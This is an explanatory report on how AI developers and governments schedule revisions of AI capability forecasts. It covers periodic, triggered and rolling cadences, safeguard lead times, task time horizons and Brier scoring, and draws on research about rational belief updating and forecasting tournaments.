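# How AI Labs and Governments Update Their Forecasts of AI Capabilities

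## What is being forecast, and three ways to schedule revisions

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do in future, and by when. AI developers and the governments that oversee them need these estimates because many safety measures take months or years to prepare. A company has to start on protections now if it expects its models to become useful to bioweapon makers next year, but could wait if it expects this in a decade. AI improves so fast that a forecast can become outdated within months, so each institution has to decide how often to revise its forecasts, how far ahead they should reach and who is responsible for them.

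A government that acts too early can entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

### Tests, forecasts and decisions

Discussions of AI risk often run together a test, a prediction and a decision.

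A capability evaluation tests what an existing model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives an example from biology in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Novices attempt the simulated core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

A capability forecast is a dated estimate, preferably a numerical one, of what AI systems will be able to do in the future. For the same risk, it might be "a 30% chance that by the end of 2027 some public model will double the novices' success rate". Nobody can settle that today by running the trial, because the model may not exist yet.

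A threshold determination is an institution's formal decision that a model has crossed a capability threshold, has not crossed it, or may have. Many developers set these thresholds in advance, at levels of ability that they say require stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety rules of the company behind the Claude models, is the ability to significantly help people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Those companies had decided that their models may have crossed a threshold.

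The people who test a model may not be the ones who make decisions about it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and stated that it was collecting evidence about the model's ability to do AI research. It was not trying to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may also separate their own testers from final decision-makers so that the technical experts do not work directly under project pressure.

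### Calendar, trigger or always open

Cadence is how often an institution revises a forecast or an assessment. Under a periodic schedule, it revises at fixed calendar intervals, such as every quarter. Under an event-triggered schedule, it revises when a condition it chose in advance is met, such as the release of a new model or a given growth in computing power. Under a rolling schedule, the forecast stays open to revision and someone changes it whenever new evidence warrants, as participants do on public forecasting platforms.

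A calendar schedule lets staff plan and lets outsiders notice a missed date, but capabilities can jump the day after a review. Revising after a trigger event catches such a jump, provided that somebody picked the right event and is measuring it. A rolling forecast avoids both problems but has no set review date, so an unchanged number may mean that nothing happened or that nobody checked. A rolling schedule therefore makes it especially important to have a forecast owner, the person or body responsible for making, revising and answering for the forecast.

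In practice, institutions mix these schedules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to assess its systems quarterly, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Microsoft runs a light screening test at set points in a model's development and repeats it at least every six months, because later fine-tuning and new tools can add abilities to a finished model. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, with extra analyses in between when a model is significantly more capable.

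Legal rules also combine fixed schedules with updates triggered by events. California's Senate Bill 53 requires one report for each new frontier model and another, by default every three months, on a developer's internal use of its models. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and whenever they have reason to believe that their case for a model's safety no longer holds. Rolling updates are rarer. The Frontier Model Forum mentions dashboards that let some developers watch for capability jumps in real time, but adds that these are not yet established practice.

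Almost all of these rules schedule evaluations. The EU's code requires forecasting, but a company could follow all the others without ever writing down a probability about next year's models.

### Why a test is not enough

Safeguards have a lead time, which is the time needed to put one in place after a company decides to build it. If the company waits to start until tests find a dangerous ability in a model, it can't switch the protection on right away.

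Suppose that a company starts an assessment every six months, that each takes one month, and that a safeguard takes six months to build. An assessment that starts today reports in month 1, and a safeguard ordered then is ready in month 7. If the company prefers to wait for the next assessment, that one starts in month 6 and reports in month 7, and the safeguard is ready in month 13. A model that crosses the threshold in month 10 will therefore arrive before the safeguard unless today's assessment foresaw it. So each assessment has to look 13 months ahead:

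look-ahead = cadence + length of assessment + lead time = 6 + 1 + 6 = 13 months

A crossing before month 7 is already too late for today's assessment. The previous one had to catch it.

| Cadence | Next assessment starts | Next assessment reports | Safeguard ready (= look-ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | month 6 | month 7 | month 13 |
| 3 months | month 3 | month 4 | month 10 |
| 1 month | month 1 | month 2 | month 8 |

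Assessing every three months instead of every six shortens the look-ahead by only three months. A company that started a new assessment every day would still have to forecast about seven months ahead, because testing takes a month and building takes six. Cutting the building lead time from six months to three would also shorten the look-ahead by three months.

If anything, the assumed month of testing is too long. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and that more thorough tests of models near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings need following up. For most plausible numbers, the lead time makes up most of the total.

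A company can partly avoid forecasting by holding a model back until the safeguard is ready, and METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies. If the company does stop, a test is enough, but deployment may be delayed by up to the full lead time. A government may not have that option with models it does not control. A company can also leave a safety margin. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic checked that its models fell "sufficiently far below" its thresholds. But how far is sufficient depends on how much models will improve before the next check, so the margin relies on an unstated forecast.

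*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that security measures respond primarily to capabilities that models have demonstrated, while planners assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Its reasoning is that a dangerous capability that finds a government unprepared does far more harm than testing infrastructure built too early. That seems right for cheap preparations such as test facilities. It is less obvious for safeguards that are expensive or hinder legitimate users, where the probability that the capability arrives early matters as well as the earliest date it could arrive.

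### Fixed dates and moving windows

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. If the question has a fixed date ("by the end of 2030"), the horizon shrinks with each revision. If it has a moving window ("within the next 12 months"), the horizon stays the same, but each revision answers a slightly different question.

This can make an honest forecaster's two series of numbers move in opposite directions. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a model will cross some threshold by the end of 2030, spread evenly at 10 percentage points a year. The year 2027 passes with no crossing and no other news. Of the original 100 points, 90 remain possible, and 30 of those fall before the end of 2030, so the fixed-date forecast drops to 33%. The one-year moving-window forecast rises from 10% to 11%, which is 10 points out of 90. Someone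 who saw only one series might think the forecaster had become more relaxed or less relaxed, depending on which one they saw.

A safety team always needs a forecast that covers its total lead time, such as the next 13 months, so it needs a moving window. Fixed dates make it easier to see whether a forecaster's later revisions improved on the earlier ones, because all of them concern the same outcome.

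### Measuring progress: effective compute and task time horizon

Triggers and forecasts both require a measurable quantity. One is effective compute, a rough measure of progress between models that adjusts training computation for improvements in algorithms. In Anthropic's example, if computation grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. If that growth takes a year, doubling the rate of progress would produce two years' growth in one, an increase of 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

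Anthropic's earlier policy, which METR reproduces, used effective compute as a trigger. The company would run a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements, whichever came first. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would come first. At 81-fold growth, it takes about 3.8 months, so the compute threshold would come first. Unlike a calendar, a compute trigger therefore makes assessments more frequent when progress speeds up. However, it misses improvements made outside the initial training. Anthropic counted fine-tuning in months because it had no measure of its effect, and Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

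A more direct measure is the task time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, with length meaning the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, which come largely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

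p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% task time horizon. The 80% figure is shorter: with b = 1 it would be a quarter of h.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents typically finish such tasks several times faster, so the result does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

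A forecast using this measure can be exact enough to check. On January 14, 2026, when the best measured result was about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of that year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that by early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and the forecast already felt much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for the new model's result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains the whole range between Cotra's two percentiles. When the measure is that noisy, two revisions a month apart may differ only because of which tasks happened to be in the test.

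METR warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length would grow twelvefold over the 13-month look-ahead and sevenfold over the 10-month one. If it doubled every six months, roughly the pace Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025, it would grow by a factor of about 4.5 over 13 months.

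The measure is less informative about work that a computer cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although the newest models came closer than those from a year earlier.

Equal steps on the scale don't represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the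 same amount, as a degree Celsius does. A forecast of "40 hours by December" can still be checked, but deciding what it implies for bioweapons or cyberattacks requires a further judgment.

### Accuracy and use

The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Cotra's 80th percentile of about 40 hours implies a 20% chance of a figure above 40:

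- If the figure ends above 40 hours: (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64
- If it does not: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

Researchers average such scores over many questions. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Some studies add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. On that scale, the two results above become 1.28 and 0.08, and always answering 50% gets 0.5, so readers need to know which scale a study used to interpret its scores.

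Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happens. Use means that someone with power over a decision takes the forecast into account, for example by starting on a safeguard. A research team may score well by correctly predicting that a threshold will be crossed in ten months, but the safeguard won't be ready in time if nobody with a budget reads the forecast or if the safeguard takes a year to build. A company may also act on an inaccurate forecast that puts the crossing in 2027, and have its protections ready two years before the threshold is crossed.

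The Brier score doesn't account for the different consequences of underestimating and overestimating the chance that a model will cross a threshold. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to a crossing that happens gets 0.81, the same score as one who gives a 90% chance to a crossing that doesn't happen. For the company, the first error may mean having a dangerous model without a safeguard, while the second may mean having a safeguard in place early.

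## What the mathematics of updating says about timing

Nobody can compute a Brier score until the outcome is known, and for a forecast about 2030 that is too late for the people who rely on it. Probability theory offers some earlier checks. They use only how a forecaster's numbers change from one revision to the next, so a reviewer can apply them without knowing anything about AI. A separate result from control engineering compares revising on a fixed schedule with revising after a trigger.

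### Revisions should come as a surprise

Suppose that a forecaster gives a 40% chance that some model will cross a threshold by the end of 2028. A test result due next week will move the forecast either up to 60% or down to 30%. The 40% makes sense only if the forecaster thinks the rise has a one in three chance:

1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 30% = 40%

If the two results seemed equally likely, next week's forecast would average 45%, and the forecaster ought to say 45% today. The general rule is that a rational forecast's expected next value equals its present value:

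E[p(t+1)] = p(t)

Here p(t) is the forecast now, and E is the probability-weighted average over everything that might happen before the next revision. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The rule holds for questions with a fixed date, but forecasts for a moving window can change in a predictable direction even when the forecaster has made no mistake.

If a forecaster follows the rule, nobody can predict the next revision from the earlier ones, so successive revisions should be uncorrelated. The economist William Nordhaus used this to test forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). In 50 of 51 tests, the correlation was positive, which means that revisions tended to be followed by others in the same direction.

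If each of an institution's forecast revisions is on average half the size of the previous one, a 6-point rise this quarter will be followed by an average rise of 3 points next quarter and 1.5 the quarter after, for about 6 more points in total. The institution already has the evidence for a 12-point rise but is raising its forecast gradually. A company that needs six months to build a safeguard would get part of the warning after it should have started work.

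*The Nordhaus Test with Many Zeros* (2020), a later study, instead finds very slight overreaction at most forecast horizons among individual forecasters in the Blue Chip survey of the US economy from 1985 to 2020. These forecasters often leave a number unchanged, and the paper treats this as a revision too small to report rather than a revision of exactly zero. Forecasters who revised their numbers did no better than those who left them alone. So an institution can't assume from research on other forecasters that it updates too slowly, and has to check its own record.

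### A forecast can fall every month and still be rational

A sound forecast can fall for six months in a row, so such a run doesn't prove that the forecaster was slow to accept the evidence. The martingale rule requires only that the next forecast equal the current one on average, and many small falls can balance a rare large rise.

Take an event that has a 5% chance of happening each month, and a forecaster who has to say whether it will happen within 12 months. The chance is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. If nothing happens, less time remains and the forecast drops:

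| Quiet months so far | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46.0% |
| 1 | 43.1% |
| 3 | 37.0% |
| 6 | 26.5% |
| 9 | 14.3% |
| 11 | 5.0% |

Anyone could guess that next month's number will probably be lower. The forecast is still rational, because in the first month there is a 5% chance that the event happens and the forecast jumps to 100%:

0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 43.1% = 46.0%

Over the first six months, the forecast has about a 26% chance of jumping to 100% and a 74% chance of sinking to about 26%, which again averages 46%. A forecaster who started at 26% to anticipate the likely decline would be wrong, because the event happens 46% of the time.

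Forecasts of dates can behave in the same way. With a 5% chance every month, the expected wait is always 20 months, so after each quiet month the expected date slips by another month. After two quiet years the forecaster still says 20 months, which looks foolish. But one time in 20 the event happens in the coming month, 19 months ahead of the expected date, and that balances the 19 times in 20 when the date slips by one. (A forecaster who was unsure about the 5% would also lower it as quiet months piled up.)

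Forecasts can drift even without a deadline. Someone who is 80% sure of an outcome usually expects the next piece of evidence to support it. They might have a five in six chance of moving up to 84% and a one in six chance of falling to 60%, which averages 80%. Most of the time, their forecast will rise in a series of small steps.

Telling harmless drift from sluggish updating takes more than one question. The drift is harmless if events a forecaster gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, however close the question is to resolving. If they happen 95% of the time when the question is close to resolving, the forecaster is lagging behind the evidence. A single drifting forecast is weak evidence of sluggishness. If sluggish forecasters produce such a drift twice as often as sound ones, a reviewer who starts at even odds should, after seeing it, put the chance that the forecaster is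 sluggish at two in three.

Nordhaus's test also goes wrong if the reviewer looks only at AI thresholds that no model has crossed yet. That sample will include many forecasts that fell step by step and none that jumped to 100%, so the revisions will seem predictable even if every forecaster was rational.

### How much a forecast should move in total

The martingale rule also determines how much a forecast should move over its whole life. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by squaring each revision and adding up the squares. The expected total follows in three steps:

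1. Since the expected revision is zero, each revision raises the expected value of p² by the expected square of that revision.
2. When the question resolves, p is either 0 or 1, so p² equals p. The expected value of p at that point is still the starting forecast.
3. Between the start and the end, the expected value of p² therefore rises from p² to p, and this rise must equal the expected sum of the squared revisions:

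expected movement = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The squared changes in a forecast that starts at 50% should add up to 0.25 on average, and those in a forecast that starts at 10% should add up to 0.09. In the 12-month example, the expected total is 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248. The total is only 0.018 in a year without the event, and it averages 0.52 in years when the event happens. Weighted by their probabilities of 54% and 46%, these average 0.248.

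The total doesn't depend on how often anyone revises. As Augenblick and Rabin point out, the equality still holds for someone who sees the forecaster's beliefs only at certain dates. A slower cadence packs the same expected movement into fewer and larger revisions. For a two-year question that starts at 50%, with evidence arriving evenly until the end, the typical (root-mean-square) revision would be:

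| Cadence | Revisions in two years | Typical revision |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 104 | 5 points |
| Monthly | 24 | 10 points |
| Quarterly | 8 | 18 points |
| Half-yearly | 4 | 25 points |

If a committee meets twice a year and shifts such a forecast by 2 or 3 points each time, it either expects nearly all the evidence to come at the end of the forecast period or is ignoring the evidence it already has.

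How often a forecast should change depends heavily on how evenly evidence arrives. Thomas Kwa's forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* applies this arithmetic to whether humanity will survive AI. Moving from 50% to certainty in one-point steps takes 2,500 steps on average, or nearly five a week for ten years. A critic's reply to the post describes a forecaster whose 50% comes from a catastrophe that could strike without warning at any time in those ten years. That forecast changes by about a tenth of a point in a typical week and jumps at most once. Both forecasts have an expected movement of 0.25. Kwa and the critic agreed that the no-warning case rarely fits a well-informed forecaster, and that under many reasonable models a rational forecast would change by at least one point in many weeks.

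An institution's forecasts move too much when they tend to swing back towards 50% after moving away from it. The institution might order a safeguard after an impressive release, cancel it after a disappointing one and then order it again. Augenblick and Rabin link this pattern to overreacting to new evidence and neglecting what the forecaster already knew. Forecasts can move too little because a team gives new evidence too little weight, which leaves it less certain than it should be. Confirmation bias can also cause too little movement, but it makes a team too certain, because the team reads each new result as support for its first view.

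In the largest dataset of human forecasts that Augenblick and Rabin tested, 3,408 volunteers forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified. Careless reporting could explain the excess only if the errors were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 points around a true belief of 50%. Forecasts can also move too little, as did an algorithm's in-game estimates of baseball teams' chances of winning, which moved about 7% less than they should have.

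Few AI forecasters have enough resolved questions for this test. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only for datasets with a total movement of at least 3. That takes about 12 resolved questions that started at 50%, or 34 that started at 10%, and questions about dangerous abilities often start low. Even a larger record may not reveal a moderate fault. In simulations of forecasters who gave new evidence too little weight, the test detected this in 25% of samples of 30 questions and 63% of samples of 100. A single question with very little movement can never fail the test, because a forecaster who updates correctly can also move very little on one question.

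Passing doesn't prove much about diligence either, because a forecaster who misses some evidence but uses the rest properly will pass. For example, a lab that never tests for a dangerous ability could still have a consistent forecast of it.

How often a team reviews its forecast may affect whether it overreacts or underreacts to new evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, in an experiment and in market prices, that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. A team that reviews its forecast every week mostly sees weak signals and may overreact to them, while a team that waits for a major model release gets a strong signal and may adjust too little. Applying the finding to AI forecasters is a guess, but it suggests that neither schedule is automatically safer.

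Forecasters may also have reason to update slowly on purpose. The tests above treat Bayesian updating as the ideal. A Bayesian forecaster reweights theories according to how well each one predicted the new evidence, which works well if one of the theories is true. Suppose a team considers only two theories, that a new flagship model brings a dangerous jump in ability 20% of the time or that it does so 60% of the time, and the true rate is 40%. With enough data, a strict Bayesian becomes almost certain of the 60% theory, because it fits slightly better, and remains almost certain of it.

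*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) proves that a learner can do better by moving only part of the way to the Bayesian answer, and a smaller part each time. In the example, the learner ends up with half its weight on each theory and correctly forecasts 40%. The proof assumes unlimited observations from a process that never changes, which AI progress does not provide. Still, a team that suspects all of its models of AI progress are wrong has a reason to move less than Bayes' rule implies.

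### A calendar against a threshold

An institution that can make only a limited number of revisions must choose when to make them. In *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (1999), Karl Johan Åström and Bo Bernhardsson, control engineers at Lund, studied an equivalent problem for machines. They compared correcting a randomly drifting quantity at fixed intervals with correcting it whenever it had drifted too far.

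For a forecaster, the drifting quantity x is the gap between the forecast on record and the one the institution would make today. Each revision resets the gap to zero. If the forecasts are rational, the gap moves in no predictable direction, and in the simplest model its variance grows by one unit a month.

**Calendar.** The institution revises every h months. The expected squared gap is t after t months, so its average over the interval is h/2.

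**Threshold.** The institution revises whenever the gap reaches +d or −d.

- The expected value of x² grows by one unit a month. It has to reach d² before a revision, so the average time between revisions is d² months.
- The expected value of x⁴ grows at six times the current x². It has to reach d⁴, so x² added up over the whole period between revisions averages d⁴/6.
- Dividing this by the average length of the period, d², gives an average squared gap of d²/6.

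Both schedules use the same number of revisions if h = d². The average squared gap is then h/2 under the calendar and h/6 under the threshold, one third as large. A calendar would need three times as many revisions to do equally well. (Åström and Bernhardsson also give a ratio of 4.7, but that compares the threshold rule with a conventional controller that corrects errors gradually. A forecast can go straight to its new value, so 3 is the relevant figure.)

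Suppose the gap typically grows to 10 points in a month. Under a quarterly calendar, the typical (root-mean-square) gap is about 12 points. An institution that revises whenever the gap reaches 17 points will also revise every three months on average, but its typical gap is only 7 points. Under the calendar, some revisions happen when the forecast is still nearly right, and others happen only after it is badly out of date. According to *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026), later work proved that threshold rules like this one are the best possible for this kind of drift, if the number of revisions is limited and people keep using the last value between revisions.

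To know how far the recorded forecast has drifted, someone has to know what today's forecast would be. They could then just publish today's forecast, which would be a rolling schedule. The threshold rule therefore saves work only if revising takes much more effort than monitoring, for instance because a revision requires a full assessment or changes a budget. Åström and Bernhardsson find that periodic checks work nearly as well as continuous monitoring if they happen much more often than revisions.

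Assessments also take time. If a revision appears a month after the evidence behind it, the delay adds a month of drift under both schedules. With revisions every three months on average, the squared gap becomes 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 under the calendar and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 under the threshold. The threshold's squared gap is then 60% of the calendar's, compared with 33% without the delay.

Institutions may also be unable to revise twice in quick succession. Henningsson and Cervin (2006), in *Event-Based Control over Networks*, tested a threshold rule with a minimum wait after each correction against a calendar that made corrections at that same interval. The threshold rule reduced the squared error by only about 20%, but its corrections were also about 60% further apart. The error fell because the rule didn't use up a correction, and start a new waiting period, when the error was small. To match the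 calendar's error, the rule needed 64% fewer corrections.

The derivation assumes smooth drift, but evidence about AI often arrives in jumps, such as the release of a new model. Jumps don't necessarily make revising on a fixed schedule better than revising on a trigger. If every jump is visible and big enough to cross the threshold, the institution revises immediately and the gap returns to zero. But the revision comes after the jump, which may be too late to start work on a safeguard.

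### When the trigger watches the wrong thing

A more serious problem is that institutions have to watch a proxy, such as computing power or a benchmark score, that captures only part of what matters. The same model shows how good the proxy has to be.

Split the drift into a part that the proxy picks up, with a share s of the variance, and an independent part that it misses. Each full assessment corrects both. The watched part contributes s × h/6 to the average squared gap, as before. The missed part drifts until the watched part happens to set off a revision. Those intervals vary in length, and the long ones do most of the damage, so the missed part contributes (1 − s) × 5h/6. A calendar would have held it to (1 − s) × h/2. Relative to the calendar, the total error is:

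threshold error / calendar error = (5 − 4s)/3

| Share of the drift that the proxy captures | Error relative to a calendar |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.33 |
| 0% | 1.67 |

Triggered revisions work better than scheduled ones only if the proxy captures more than half of the unpredictable change. Measurement noise, such as the wide error margins on task time horizons, makes triggers less useful because it sets off revisions when nothing has changed.

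### Converting growth triggers into months

Some labs have tied their assessments to growth in effective compute. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, it grows by a factor of g^(t/12) in t months. Setting this equal to the trigger k and solving for t gives:

t = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g) months

Anthropic's illustrative figures for normal and doubled progress, 9-fold and 81-fold growth a year, give these intervals:

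| Trigger | 9-fold yearly growth | 81-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4 times | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

The intervals halve because 81 is 9 squared, which doubles ln(g). A six-month calendar would not adjust, so effective compute would grow 3-fold between assessments at the slower pace and 9-fold at the faster one. (AI that doubled researchers' productivity would not necessarily cause this speed-up. Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs to research need not double the rate of progress.)

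When assessments are triggered by growth in effective compute, doubling the pace of progress makes them twice as frequent but doesn't speed up the work that follows. If testing takes a month and building a safeguard takes six, effective compute grows another 3.6-fold before the safeguard is ready at the slower pace, and 13-fold at the faster one. With a 4-fold trigger, each assessment therefore has to cover a total of 14-fold growth at the slower pace and 52-fold at the faster one.

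Growth triggers also differ from the derivation's threshold rule. A developer plans its training runs, so it knows roughly when effective compute will have quadrupled. The trigger will fire at about that time whether or not the models have surprised anyone. To get the benefit that Åström and Bernhardsson found, an institution would have to react to errors in its own forecast, for example by reassessing whenever a new model's score falls outside the forecast's 80% range.

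Models can keep improving after their initial training without setting off a compute trigger. Suppose that effective compute grows 9-fold a year, while better fine-tuning and tools add the equivalent of another 3-fold a year that nobody counts. A 4-fold trigger fires after 7.6 months, but by then the models have improved as much as they would have from 8-fold growth. If developers stopped increasing effective compute and relied on the uncounted improvements, the trigger would never fire, and after two years the models would have gained the equivalent of a 9-fold increase without an assessment. Also requiring an assessment at least every six months would limit the uncounted growth between assessments to about 1.7-fold.

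## Forecasting tournaments: does frequent revision improve accuracy?

The best evidence on whether people who revise often also forecast better comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on about 500 questions about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. The combined forecasts of its top performers beat those of the intelligence community by about 30%, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

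### How the tournament scored a standing forecast

The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests before they started. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that 2,246 people began the first year. Their average age was 36, and most were American men. Anyone who answered enough questions earned $150 in the first year and $250 in later years, regardless of accuracy. The most accurate forecasters appeared on a leaderboard.

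Participants could revise a forecast at any time until the question closed. The project scored everyone daily, using each person's most recent forecast. It used the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, on which always answering 50% gives a score of 0.5.

Carrying old forecasts forward in this way rewards people who revise. Suppose two people each give an event a 40% chance on a 90-day question, and the event does not happen. Both score 0.32 a day at first. One never revises the forecast and averages 0.32. The other drops to 20% after a month and to 5% after two months, and averages 0.135. An institution that may need its forecast on any day would want to score its staff like this. But with this scoring, accuracy in the tournament partly reflects how often someone came back.

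The researchers randomly assigned most participants to work alone, in a team or in a prediction market, with or without training. They did not randomise how often participants revised their forecasts. They named the top 2% of each season "superforecasters" and invited them to work together the next season, so superforecasters differ from other participants in both talent and working conditions.

### Frequent revisions and small ones

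*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The data covered 481 questions, which stayed open for a median of 81 days. The study measured how many different forecasts each person gave per question, how large their revisions were on average, and how often they re-entered the same number (a "confirmation"). For example, someone who starts at 25%, re-enters 25%, moves to 45% and then drops to 9% has made three forecasts and one confirmation, with an average revision of 28 percentage points.

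On any one question, a bad first forecast produces both a poor score and a large revision. The researchers therefore split each person's questions at random into two halves, measured revision habits on one half, and used them to predict accuracy on the other, repeating this with 50 different splits. The habits were very stable. How often people revised on one half correlated at 0.98 with how often they revised on the other, compared with 0.75 for accuracy.

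An untrained forecaster with average habits had a predicted Brier score of 0.36. The table shows the prediction when one habit is a standard deviation below or above average and the others stay the same:

| Habit | Low value | Predicted score | High value | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
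| Share of forecasts that repeat the last one | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

Forecasters who revised often and forecasters who revised in small steps were both more accurate, by about the same amount. Those who did both had an average score of 0.29, while those who made large, rare revisions averaged 0.43 (lower scores are more accurate).

### First forecasts and last ones

Frequent revision and small steps helped at different times. Among people who took steps of similar size, those who revised often were no more accurate than others on their first forecast of a question. On their last forecast, frequency was the best predictor of accuracy, and people one standard deviation above average in frequency scored 0.18 standard deviations better. A habit of small steps went with a gain of 0.12 standard deviations on first forecasts but only 0.04 on last ones.

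Small revisions are therefore mostly a sign that the first forecast was close to right and needed little correction. Telling a team to make smaller revisions would not improve its first forecasts, and could make its later ones less accurate. Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters revised slightly too little on average. They recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger, and scored the final numbers. Making revisions 20 to 30% larger improved scores by just 0.3%, while making them smaller worsened scores by up to 4%.

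However, the same people moved too much by Augenblick and Rabin's test, and nearly all of the excess came from those who made large revisions. Poor first forecasts could explain both results. Suppose someone starts at 90% on weak grounds and drops to 30%, although the evidence supports 20%. By the test's measure, they have moved four times as much as a rational forecaster starting at 90% should expect to, but they still have not moved far enough.

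After their promotion, superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 in the main sample, and their average revision was 11 points instead of 20. Small revisions predicted accuracy among them as strongly as before. The estimated benefit of frequent revision was about a third smaller and could be due to chance. The sample of 175 superforecasters was too small to show that the benefit had vanished, and those who revised more still made better final forecasts. But the smaller estimate fits the idea of diminishing returns, where looking at a question three times instead of once helps more than looking seven times instead of five.

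### Did revising cause the accuracy?

People who revised often also logged in more, clicked on more news links and knew more about politics. They may have been accurate because they followed the news, with the revisions as a by-product. If they had simply been more talented, their first forecasts should also have been better, even after allowing for step size. Most likely, they gained from what they learned while the question was open. Requiring inattentive staff to submit a number every week would not give them that knowledge, and might only produce more confirmations, which were associated with slightly worse scores.

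Part of the gain on last forecasts also comes from timing, because a frequent reviser's last forecast tends to come later, when the answer is easier to see. A forecast made at the end of a question scored 0.73 standard deviations better than one made at the start. After adjusting for this, Atanasov and colleagues still found that frequent revisers did better, but by only about 0.1, so even people who rarely revise get most of the benefit when they make a fresh forecast.

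Frequent updaters may also have scored well because they lowered their forecasts as deadlines approached. About 73% of the questions depended on timing and ended with no change from the status quo. On those, anyone who lowers their probability of a change as the weeks pass will score well. When the researchers analysed the remaining questions separately, update frequency predicted accuracy almost as strongly, which suggests that this pattern does not fully explain the link. However, only 165 people had answered enough of those questions, so the estimate is rough.

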